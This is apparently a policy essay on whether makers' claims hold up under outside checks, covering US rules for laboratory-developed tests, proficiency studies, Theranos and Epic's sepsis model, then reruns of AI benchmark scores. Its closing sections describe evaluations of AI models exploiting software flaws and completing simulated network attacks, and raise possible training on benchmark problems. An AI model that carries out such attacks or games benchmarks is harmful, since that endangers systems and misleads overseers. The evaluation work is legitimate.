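Timing probably mattered, because less than two months after the FDA published its rule, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Papagiannopoulos suggests that the FDA might have won under the old approach. That is plausible, but the old approach required deference only when a statute was unclear, and Judge Jordan thought this one was clear.

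The judge found that the FDA lacked the power to make the rule at all, so he did not decide whether the rule was reasonable. The ruling is therefore not evidence that existing oversight is good enough or that the FDA's estimates were wrong.

### What remains after the ruling

The judge set the rule aside nationwide, and the government did not appeal. On 19 September 2025 the FDA removed the ten words and restored the old definition. Gonzalez (2025), writing from the laboratories' side in *Ten Words We Won't Miss*, notes that the agency kept its central estimates of benefits and costs. The FDA added that the ranges overlapped, so ending the rule might bring a net gain, and that it had not counted any effect on innovation. On its central estimates, though, the FDA was giving up $2.22 billion a year in net benefits.

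The FDA still regulates kits and other physical products that companies sell to laboratories. It may also still be able to act when a company wrongly calls a test an LDT, as it did with OvaSure in 2008. The judge defined LDTs as tests that professionals develop, validate and perform within a single laboratory, but Papagiannopoulos observes that the judge did not explain what happens when more than one organisation develops the test. A laboratory can also voluntarily seek FDA review, as GRAIL has done for Galleri.

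Other checks depend on where a patient lives or who pays. New York reviews tests on samples from the state. MolDX, a Medicare programme, assesses the technical evidence for certain molecular tests when deciding whether Medicare should cover them. A refusal can make a test commercially unviable, but the test remains legal to sell. For everyone else, no federal rule requires most LDTs to have clinical validity.

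### The 2026 review of CLIA

After the FDA's attempt failed, attention moved to CLIA. On 16 July 2026, CMS and the CDC issued a request (docket CMS-3485-NC) for public comments on the CLIA regulations, which took effect in 1992. The agencies asked how laboratories should validate LDTs, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026). They also asked about newer technologies, such as breath tests for cancer, according to CLP's *Federal Agencies Seek Input Updating Clinical Laboratory Regulations*. Comments were due by 14 September.

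The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP, 2026), one of the plaintiffs that helped to defeat the FDA's rule, wants CLIA to remain the only federal law governing LDTs. But it also wants the regulations to say explicitly that laboratories must establish clinical validity. It lists many kinds of acceptable evidence, from clinical trials to case histories, and maintains that good laboratories already do this work. AMP therefore agrees that federal rules should require clinical validity but objects to the FDA judging it.

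AMP believes that CMS can make this change without Congress, because the CLIA statute already calls for standards to assure "valid and reliable" testing. That is a more natural reading than treating a service as a device. But CMS would be basing a new duty on a law more than thirty years old, and a laboratory could bring the kind of challenge that defeated the FDA's rule. CMS would also need expertise that it said in 2024 it lacked.

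Other laboratory groups were more cautious. ADLM welcomed the end of the FDA rule and supports oversight through CLIA. In its comments, ADLM (2026) recommended that AI tools in laboratories meet the same validation and monitoring standards as other tests. The College of American Pathologists, in *CLIA's future is on the table* (2026), called for a balance between maintaining quality and avoiding unnecessary burdens.

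Critics fear that the review will weaken CLIA. In *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, Sundling (2026), a physician, urged readers to oppose broad deregulation and to ask CMS to close the LDT "loophole". She also wanted the government to reinstate CLIA's advisory committee. She cited a report from the American Society for Clinical Pathology that CMS was expected to propose a deregulatory rule after the comment period. CMS had not published a proposed rule when comments closed.

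### A bill that leaves the FDA out

On 19 May 2026, Representative Neal Dunn of Florida introduced the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* in the House of Representatives. The law firm Covington, in a 2026 analysis of the same name, calls it the first congressional proposal on regulating diagnostics since the ruling. The bill would write the court's result into law by excluding LDTs from the definition of a device, and would fill some of the gaps through CLIA.

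Two years after enactment, every LDT in clinical use would need a "reasonable assurance" of analytical and clinical validity. The laboratory would hold and judge the evidence itself, and a single type of evidence, even case histories, could be enough. Laboratories would have to enter each test in a central database with its purpose and a summary of its performance. They would have five days to report any wrong result that appeared to have caused a death, and would report other serious harm every quarter.

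Outside review under the bill would be voluntary. A laboratory could ask an approved third party, which might be the FDA, to confirm within 60 days that a test met the standard. Approval by New York or a favourable MolDX assessment would automatically count as confirmation. To encourage laboratories to seek confirmation, the bill would have Medicare treat it as equivalent to FDA clearance in national coverage decisions, and would allow a confirmed LDT to be used where a drug's approval requires a diagnostic test.

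The weak point is the handling of bad reviews. The laboratory could go to another reviewer "without prejudice", and the database has an entry for confirmations but not for refusals. A reviewer would have to alert the government only in grave cases, such as a test likely to cause serious harm, and only if the laboratory didn't promptly stop offering the test. The government could order a laboratory to stop only after raising specific scientific concerns and giving it time to answer. This would take about three months if both sides used all the time available, or six if the government thought the problem could be fixed.

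The bill would still give patients more than they have now, most importantly a national list, but it is unlikely to pass. In June it had no cosponsors and no Senate version, and Dunn is retiring at the end of the year, as the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) noted. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### How the European Union treats in-house tests

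The European Union also lets health institutions, such as hospitals, make and use their own tests without the outside certification that many commercial tests need, but it attaches conditions. Under Article 5(5) of Regulation 2017/746, the EU's law on diagnostic tests, the test must still meet the law's general requirements for safety and performance. The institution must run a quality management system, publish a declaration about the test and review its experience of using the test on patients. It may not make the test on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity.

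It must also justify why no equivalent commercial test would meet its patients' needs, a condition due to apply from the end of 2030. A hospital that measures busulfan because no approved test exists would fit this exemption well. A company selling hundreds of thousands of cancer tests would probably not qualify.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising its device laws to relax the conditions on in-house tests, including the one about equivalent commercial tests. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have to agree before the revision can become law. Without the condition about equivalent commercial tests, a hospital would have less reason to choose an externally checked test over one of its own.

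### Lessons for writing new rules

The FDA's restraint was reasonable in 1976, but it left the agency with almost no record of using the power it claimed. Early on, it could have asked laboratories just for a list of their tests. The laboratories might have sued and won, since the ruling rested mainly on the statute's text. But Congress would then have known decades earlier that the law had a gap, when there were far fewer tests.

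Exempting a product because of where it is made also gives companies a reason to arrange their business around the exemption. A company may need premarket review to sell kits to a hundred laboratories, but not to have the same samples mailed to a single laboratory of its own. Dunn's bill would widen this loophole by letting a company run an LDT in any qualified laboratory under the same corporate parent. The EU's limits on scale and transfer come closer to targeting what matters, which is how many patients depend on the result and whether the people who made the test are also treating them. AI law could create a similar loophole if it covered the models a company releases but not those it uses internally.

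The longer a government waits, the more it costs to bring existing products under new rules. The FDA's exemption for tests already on the market made its rule affordable and protected patients who relied on those tests, but it also meant that most tests in use would at first be outside the full rules. At about 10,000 new tests a year, it would have taken nearly eight years for the number of tests under the full rules to match the number already in use. Frontier AI developers replace their models within months, so a law that exempted existing models would soon apply to most of those in use. The lasting expense would be checking new models quickly enough.

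## Do laboratories' own claims hold up when outsiders check them?

Laboratories' claims mostly hold up for common, well-studied targets and fail more often for rare or faint ones. The 2025 ruling settled only who has authority over LDTs, so both sides still rely on a small set of outside checks when they argue about test quality. The most complete evidence comes from cancer genetics, where many hospitals run their own tests even when an FDA-approved kit exists, and a wrong result can put a patient on a drug that will not work.

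### High scores on proficiency samples

The laboratories' best evidence comes from proficiency testing by the College of American Pathologists (CAP). *Comparison of laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved assays* (Kim, Bartley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 6,897 responses from laboratories that had tested CAP's samples for mutations in BRAF, EGFR and KRAS, three genes that doctors check before choosing certain cancer drugs. Some laboratories used laboratory-developed tests (LDTs), and others used companion diagnostics, which the FDA has approved for deciding who should get a particular drug. Both groups got more than 97% of answers right, and on the few rare variants where results differed, neither group was consistently better.

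The large number of responses came from only 35 different samples. CAP also had an interest in the outcome, because it runs the testing programme. The authors told an interviewer in *Most Laboratory Testing For Cancer-Causing Gene Mutations Found Reliable* that they were all CAP staff or members of its molecular oncology committee, though they reported no conflicts of interest.

More than 60% of the laboratories using an approved test had changed the procedure, for example to accept other sample types or samples with less tumour. A changed kit counts as an LDT, so the FDA objected that the study had mainly compared LDTs with other LDTs. This is a fair objection to the claim that LDTs match approved tests, but it does not change the 97% figure. The changes are also a problem for the FDA, because if most laboratories alter the kits they buy, the agency has often reviewed a procedure that patients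 do not get.

Merker and colleagues (2019) found that laboratories' results agreed very closely on CAP's samples for cancer sequencing. In its September 2026 comments on CLIA, AMP cited both studies as evidence that laboratories had performed excellently for a decade or more.

Proficiency testing checks whether staff can run a test that should already have been validated. The FDA does not accept proficiency results as evidence that the test is valid. It argues that the samples are artificial and usually easier than patients' samples, that they don't test the whole procedure, and that pooled results can hide a laboratory's poor performance.

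European exercises with more realistic material also went well. *Performance and Cost Efficiency of KRAS Mutation Testing for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* describes a French national exercise in which 40 laboratories, some using in-house methods, produced 5,448 KRAS results. On DNA from preserved tissue, they reported one false positive in 1,128 results. In the Netherlands, *RAS testing in metastatic colorectal cancer* compared 17 pathology centres with a reference laboratory. They agreed on all 163 samples for which both had tested for the same RAS mutations. But the reference laboratory found three RAS mutations and seven BRAF mutations that the centres had not looked for. The 100% agreement excludes these, although a patient with one of the missed RAS mutations would have received a wrong answer.

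### The SPOT/Dx pilot

Critics of LDTs most often cite a pilot study called SPOT/Dx. Its organisers, who included drug companies, insurers, laboratories and patient advocates, wanted to compare LDTs with one FDA-approved test, the Praxis Extended RAS Panel. Praxis tests people with advanced colorectal cancer for mutations in the RAS genes KRAS and NRAS. The drug panitumumab does not work in patients with these mutations, so a laboratory that misses one may delay a better treatment.

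Pfeifer and colleagues (2022), in *Reference Samples to Compare Next-Generation Sequencing Test Performance for Oncology Therapeutics*, report the results. The organisers used 36 variants, present in either 5% or 15% of the copies of the gene. They sent laboratories two kinds of material:

- "Wet" samples were human cells engineered to carry the mutations and preserved like hospital tumour tissue, so that laboratories had to carry out the whole test.
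- "Dry" samples were sequencing data files with mutations inserted, which tested only the laboratory's software and its interpretation.

Of the 19 laboratories that analysed both, seven reported every variant correctly. Three made fewer than five errors and nine made five or more. Most of the errors were missed variants.

*Diagnostic Quality Assurance Pilot* (Allen, Aronson and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by people involved in running the study, reports that laboratories had most trouble with changes to two or three neighbouring letters of DNA and with variants near the lowest level their tests could detect. The multi-letter changes also caused errors in the dry files, which involved no chemistry, so the organisers suspected that some laboratories were using outdated software. One clinician said the results had shaken their confidence in pathologists' reports: "I don't know what to do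 now, and I'm not sure who to trust."

The companies behind the approved test had a stake in the study. Amgen, which makes panitumumab, and its partner Illumina had put Praxis forward for the comparison, and an Illumina vice-president co-wrote the white paper. The design also had weaknesses. The laboratories volunteered, so they may be better than average. Many laboratories' software did not readily accept outside data files, so some errors on the dry samples may be due to the format of the exercise. The organisers did not collect the reports that doctors would have read, in which laboratories might have explained their doubts.

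The pilot's comparison of Praxis with laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) is weaker than the FDA suggests. The FDA calls it one of the only reliable head-to-head comparisons between LDTs and an approved test, and notes that Praxis identified every variant correctly. But only one laboratory ran Praxis, and the variants were chosen to match those Praxis detects. Seven laboratories using LDTs also had perfect scores. A fair comparison would need many ordinary hospitals to run Praxis too, including those that would have altered the procedure.

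CAP had helped run the pilot, but its molecular oncology committee later disputed what the results meant. In *SPOT/Dx Pilot Reanalysis and College of American Pathologists Proficiency Testing*, Zehir, Nardi and colleagues (2024) rescored the data using the methods of CAP's own programme and adjusted for what they considered confounding conditions. By this scoring, laboratories found 96.8% of the single-letter variants and 81.1% of the multi-letter ones. Zehir and colleagues argued that nobody should use the pilot to market products or change policy for all molecular cancer testing.

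The FDA replied that even after the rescoring, only eight of the 19 laboratories had reported everything correctly and four had made more than five errors. In a press release, the College of American Pathologists (2023) presented the reanalysis as a reason for patients to trust laboratories that use its proficiency testing. The word "excellent" in the paper's full title is fair for single-letter variants but hard to defend for other variants, because laboratories missed almost one in five of them.

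### How 97% accuracy fits with seven perfect scores out of 19

Kim's result and the pilot's headline result differ less than they seem to, because Kim's is based on the share of correct answers and the pilot's on the number of laboratories with perfect scores. A laboratory that gets each variant right 97% of the time has only about a one-in-three chance of getting all 36 right (0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.33). If all 19 laboratories had been that accurate, about six would have had perfect scores, close to the seven that did.

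However, chance does not explain the laboratories with many errors. If a laboratory were 97% accurate and its errors were independent, it would make five or more mistakes in 36 only about once in 200 attempts. Nine of the 19 laboratories made that many on the original scoring. The errors must have been concentrated in weaker laboratories, or in variants that particular tests could not read.

The choice of samples also affects how well laboratories perform. In a British exercise, laboratories received a manufactured reference sample with several mutations at low levels. According to *Results of the UK NEQAS for Molecular Genetics reference sample analysis*, only 36.8% to 69% of the laboratories found the clinically relevant KRAS variants, which were present at 4.3%, while more than two-thirds found the NRAS variants, which were present at 7.4%.

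| Samples | Correct results | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Routine proficiency samples for three genes | Over 97% of responses | Kim and colleagues |
| Single-letter RAS variants in the pilot, rescored | 96.8% of variants | Zehir and colleagues |
| Multi-letter RAS variants in CAP's programme, 2019–2022 | 91.8% of variants | Zehir and colleagues |
| Multi-letter RAS variants in the pilot, rescored | 81.1% of variants | Zehir and colleagues |
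| KRAS variants at a level of 4.3% | 36.8% to 69% of laboratories | *Results of the UK NEQAS for Molecular Genetics reference sample analysis* |

How much the hard samples matter to patients depends on how often doctors see such variants. Zehir and colleagues describe the pilot's multi-letter variants as ranging from rare to never observed, but these variants made up 18% of those in the rescored data. Laboratories missed 6% of all the variants in that data. If only one RAS mutation in 100 were multi-letter, the same laboratories would miss about 3.4% of mutations. The lower figure is the better guide to an average patient's risk, while the results on hard variants matter more to patients who have one, though they can't know in advance that they do.

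Laboratories can also detect the same mutation but report it differently. *A concordance study among 26 NGS laboratories* compared laboratories taking part in a large US National Cancer Institute trial with the trial's central laboratory. Each laboratory's average agreement on detecting small variants was above 95.4%. Agreement was lower on which variants remained after each laboratory's software filtered the results. An exercise that scores only detection will miss these differences in reporting.

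### What reviewers found in laboratories' evidence

Reviews of laboratories' evidence find problems more often than exercises that send laboratories samples to test. New York State told the FDA that more than half of the original applications laboratories sent to its programme could not be approved as submitted, because of design flaws, inadequate validation data and process problems that cast doubt on the results. One application had an error that would have endangered patients.

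New York's figure shows that laboratories often consider a test ready when an informed outsider reading the same file does not. It does not mean that more than half of LDTs give wrong answers, because an application may fail when the laboratory left out a study it had done or did too few repeats of a test that works well. Many laboratories fix the problem and win approval.

The FDA described 26 submissions for LDTs with inadequate validation, at least 22 of them from CLIA-certified laboratories. In one case from 2021, a laboratory sought clearance for a test that monitors acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, during and after treatment. According to the FDA, the laboratory had used only one specimen to check how long samples stay stable, when the agency recommends at least ten, and had included samples of the wrong type in its clinical study.

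The laboratory replied that leading journals had published studies supporting its technique. The FDA checked the three it cited and found that one was only a feasibility study, one used a different version of the test, and one concerned a different disease. The laboratory withdrew its application and complained that the process had taken nine years and cost over $1 million, though much of that time went on voluntary consultations before it applied. It also maintained that its data were sufficient and that the test had become standard care. The FDA objected that the evidence did not establish that the test's results were right, though it never showed that they were wrong.

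In an earlier collection, the FDA argued more openly for regulation. In November 2015, just before a congressional hearing, it published 20 case studies of LDTs that it thought had harmed patients or might have. Sachs (2015), in *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory Developed Tests*, suggested that the timing was partly a response to questions at the previous hearing about whether there was evidence of harm. The official who wrote the report recalled in an article for CSPI that the tests included some for Lyme disease, ovarian cancer and breast cancer risk. A month after the report, the Association for Molecular Pathology challenged the cases in *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015), objecting that such a report should rest on complete scientific evidence. Even if the FDA was right about all 20, it chose them because they were bad, so they show that serious failures happen but cannot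 be used to estimate how often.

The FDA has withdrawn some of its evidence on laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) under criticism. It had cited a study that found large differences between laboratories' measurements of tumour mutational burden, a count of mutations that helps predict who will benefit from immunotherapy. It later acknowledged that the study included two FDA-authorised tests and did not show that LDTs performed worse. It also stopped citing a study of EGFR tests after a critic pointed out that a company with an interest in the result had paid for it and that the LDTs were European. Differences in such studies can be small. *The Clinical and Economic Impact of Inaccurate EGFR Mutation Tests* used trial data in which the LDTs had a sensitivity of 96.8%, against 98.1% for the approved test.

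Some failures occur when laboratories misinterpret a result. The FDA cites Manrai and colleagues (2016), who studied genetic tests for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Several patients of African or unspecified ancestry had received false positives because laboratories had classed harmless variants as dangerous. In laboratory medicine, this is a failure of clinical validity. Rerunning the test would not have revealed the error, because outsiders would have found the same variant. The genetic studies that laboratories relied on had included too few people of diverse ancestry, and the FDA accepts that its authorised tests face the same shortage of data.

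A *New York Times* investigation, cited in the CSPI article, found that prenatal screening tests for some rare genetic disorders were "more often wrong than right". That refers to positive results. When a disorder is rare, most positive results can be false even if the test is very accurate. In at least one reported case, a woman ended her pregnancy needlessly because of a test result.

### Emergency tests for COVID-19

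During the pandemic, the FDA saw evidence from many laboratories that would not normally have submitted any. The agency usually exercises restraint in regulating laboratory-developed tests, but not those for declared emergencies, so it generally expected laboratories to apply for emergency authorisation. Although the evidence requirements were lighter than usual, the FDA found that many of the validation packages laboratories described as complete were insufficient, and many of the laboratories were already testing patients.

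Laboratories attributed some of this to the great pressure they were under, with shortages of chemicals and demands to expand testing overnight. One academic centre told the FDA that it had deliberately sent minimal data to get quick feedback on what else to do, and that it knew of no colleague who had submitted the data they would normally consider sufficient. Thin applications are therefore poor evidence of how such laboratories usually work.

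The FDA also said it had found similar problems in tests from commercial manufacturers. These findings support outside review of emergency tests, whoever makes them, but do not suggest that laboratories validate their tests less well than companies that sell kits.

### Theranos

Theranos, a defunct company, sold laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) and claimed to diagnose many conditions from a finger prick of blood. *Startup Ethics* describes former employee Erika Cheung's testimony about how the company handled failed checks. Before testing a patient's vitamin D, she ran a sample with a known value on one of the company's machines. A result more than two standard deviations from that value counted as a failure, and the machine failed twice. An employee from the research laboratory then deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's sample and sent out the result. Cheung said that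 this happened frequently and that the company had no definition of an outlier.

A machine that was working properly would fail such a check by chance about 5% of the time, and two independent checks in a row about 0.2% of the time. Two failures in a row were therefore good evidence of a fault. Deleting data points removed that evidence from the record, so an inspector who read only the final quality-control results would have thought the machine had passed.

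Outsiders could still find a problem with Theranos's tests without access to its machines or records, by buying the tests and comparing the results with those of other laboratories. For a 2016 study, Kidd and colleagues sent 60 healthy adults for 22 common blood tests at Theranos and at two large conventional laboratories. Theranos reported values outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the conventional laboratories. The study could not establish which laboratory was right about any one person, because nobody knew the true values, and results also varied between the conventional laboratories. But healthy people should not get abnormal results so much more often from one company.

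### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which makes electronic health record software, also sells an AI model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs fail. An accurate early warning would be valuable because quick treatment saves lives. The model works like a diagnostic test, and hundreds of US hospitals have installed it.

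The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its model. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested that version on about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and about one in eight of those alerts was correct.

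*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest was below Michigan's result and slightly worse than guessing, while the highest matched the top of Epic's range. The company's figure could therefore have been accurate for the hospitals where it was measured and still have been of little use for predicting performance at other hospitals.

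Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own data instead of applying one fixed formula everywhere, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. It seems to be a real improvement. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2026 study of 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But performance still varied considerably between institutions, and staff received a great many alerts, few of which were correct. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients, which many do not do before installing such tools.

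A model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alerts, because most patients never develop sepsis. If 5% of patients develop it, and a hospital sets the model to catch 80% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest, only about 17% of flagged patients will have sepsis. The AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common sepsis is.

Careful researchers may also make different choices when they check the model. Doctors use several definitions of sepsis, and the second version was trained on one of them, so a checker who uses another may get a different accuracy from the same alerts. Researchers must also decide whether to judge each score or each patient. The model scores patients repeatedly, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each score had a 0.5% chance of wrongly triggering an alert, and the scores were independent, 39% of patients without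 sepsis would trigger at least one alert in 100 scores. Real scores are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 0.5%. A hospital comparing Epic's figure with an outsider's needs to know whether both are based on the same definition of sepsis and the same unit, scores or patients.

The timing of alerts also matters, because the second version's inputs include the drugs and procedures a patient has already received. A doctor who suspects sepsis will often order antibiotics, so the model could score well partly by detecting that suspicion. To find out whether the model helps, researchers would have to count how often it alerts staff before they have acted.

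### How often claims fail

No one knows what share of LDTs fail to do what their makers claim, and the available figures are too far apart to settle the question. The FDA's file of problem tests contains 52 concerns first identified between 2008 and 2023, or fewer than one for every 1,000 of the roughly 79,000 LDTs the agency estimated were on offer. That rate is surely too low, because laboratories did not have to report problems with most LDTs. In New York, more than half of original applications could not be approved, but that figure includes applications with incomplete paperwork as well as bad tests.

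The FDA's count of concerns doesn't show a reliable trend. It rose from four in 2008–2011 to 23 in 2020–2023, which the agency regards as a growing problem, but laboratories also ran more tests, and more complex ones, in the later years, and the FDA may have been looking harder.

Laboratories' claims to measure a common, well-understood target are usually right, at least among laboratories that take part in outside exercises. Accuracy falls for rare variants, for faint signals and where software has to interpret the data. Much less is known about clinical validity, which concerns what a result means for the patient. None of the multi-laboratory exercises in cancer genetics tested it, because each tested only whether laboratories could find a mutation whose medical meaning was already settled. Yet some of the most harmful known failures, including OvaSure's, were failures of clinical validity.

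A national list of tests would let reviewers measure the failure rate. They could draw 300 tests at random, examine the evidence for each and run samples with known results where these exist. This would estimate the share of tests with serious faults to within about six percentage points, at a small fraction of the cost of reviewing all 79,000. New York could already do this with its public list, but its reviewers have approved every test on that list, so they would learn little about tests that no laboratory has submitted.

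## Do AI developers' reported scores hold up when outsiders rerun them?

Reported scores on standard question-and-answer tests mostly hold up. An AI model is easier to recheck than a blood test because anyone with access to it can ask it the same questions, without needing patients' samples. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies progress in AI, reran GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions that Claude Fable 5's safeguards partly blocked. It compared its own scores with the reported ones for one leading model from each of eight developers.

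| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
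| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of these differences exceeded one standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance moves a score away from the model's true accuracy. A difference usually counts as statistically significant at about two standard errors. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overestimate their scores systematically. It also found no sign that developers inflated scores by having a model answer each question many times and submitting its most common answer.

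### How large an overstatement the comparison would catch

The reported score would have had to exceed Epoch's by 3.9 points for Grok 4 and by 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 for the difference to count as significant. An actual overstatement of that size would still go undetected about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. A developer would have to exaggerate by 5.6 to 9 points, depending on the model, for Epoch to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The three highest reported scores in the table are within 1.8 points of each other, so the third-placed developer could have claimed first place with an exaggeration far too small for Epoch to detect.

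Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch's. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, at least six of eight would favour the developer about 14% of the time. Mistral published no GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. Without that result, six of seven differences favour the developer, which chance would produce about 6% of the time. Those seven reported scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 3.1. The table is therefore good evidence that developers don't generally add four or five points, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they add one.

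The scores also agree more closely than the standard errors would predict. If those errors described the real noise, all eight differences would fall within one standard error only about 5% of the time. The agreement is probably this close because Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard set would move both scores together. Comparing individual answers would remove that shared noise and could reveal smaller exaggerations.

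The comparison covers one model per developer and one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, which is easy to rerun because the model only has to answer questions. A rerun cannot show whether the questions leaked into a model's training data or whether a developer left out its worse results.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known reported score that outsiders could not reproduce is OpenAI's result for its o3 model on FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced that o3 had scored over 25%. No other model had passed 2%. Chen specified that o3 had used "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it had an unusually large amount of computing power for each problem, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch tested the public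 version, which scored about 10%, and published the result. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, gives the publication date as 18 April. Later models have scored far higher than both figures.

Chance cannot explain the 15-point gap, since it would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points on sets of this size. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The different problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means solving 45. If the larger set contained all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new problems would score 16%, which is still above the roughly 10% that Epoch measured.

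The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark, had tested a prerelease version of o3 and confirmed that the public version was different. Chen's figure may well have been accurate for the system he described, and he did mention the computing power, but it was a poor guide to the product customers received four months later. GRAIL faced a similar problem when it changed Galleri after its main studies.

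Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still finalising that set when it published the explanation. Their contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's role, and OpenAI gave it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a general impression among them that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test.

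OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and it denied using them to guide o3's development. Outsiders could not check either statement. Epoch later published a score less than half of OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's funding did not stop it from reporting unfavorable results. Epoch also had other funding. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving of $4.1 million in April 2024 and $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch's lower score does not settle whether OpenAI misused its access, though, because training on the problems would have raised both scores.

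### Agent benchmarks, where the setup is part of the score

Many of the most important benchmarks in 2026 test agents, models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. An agent's score depends on the software around the model, the computing budget and the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected about fifteen hacking benchmarks, and its notes show how much the scoring rules vary.

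| Benchmark | Whose results | What counts as the score |
|---|---|---|
| UK government's hacking challenges | UK AI Security Institute | Average success on a single attempt |
| CVE-Bench | OpenAI | The same, on 34 of the 40 tasks |
| SCONE-Bench | Anthropic | At least one success in 8 attempts |
| OpenAI's hacking challenges | OpenAI | At least one success in 12 attempts |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | OpenAI | At least one success in 16 attempts |

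A model with a 10% chance of succeeding at each task on any one attempt would score 10% with one attempt per task, 57% with eight, 72% with twelve and 81% with sixteen. Allowing several attempts makes sense when modeling an attacker who can retry freely and needs only one success, while the single-attempt rate matters to a company that wants to rely on a model. But an outsider who reran one of OpenAI's simulated networks once per task would get a much lower score than OpenAI did, even if neither had made a mistake.

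OpenAI also rebuilt the setup for its hacking challenges between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch treated the old and new results as two separate benchmarks. In CyberGym, a model must crash a program through one specific known flaw. Anthropic reports that frontier models cause a crash more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Epoch suspected that the instructions did not make the stricter rule clear enough. If so, a low score might partly reflect a misunderstanding of the task.

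Developers' scores are easier to compare when one outside body designs the test. The security company Irregular developed CyScenarioBench, and although the developers published their own results on it, Irregular confirmed to Epoch that those results were comparable. Anthropic reported 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored zero.

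### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, describing it as a "leap" in finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and instead gave selected organisations access to secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

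Most outsiders therefore could not test the claim. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who did not doubt some of the results but reasonably complained that the conditions and the role people had played were unclear. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous also protects its claims about that model from scrutiny, whether or not it means to.

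The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did get access, and it ran its own tests rather than repeating Anthropic's. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

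AISI cautioned that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results support Anthropic's general claim of a large advance, but they do not confirm its specific claims about operating systems and browsers.

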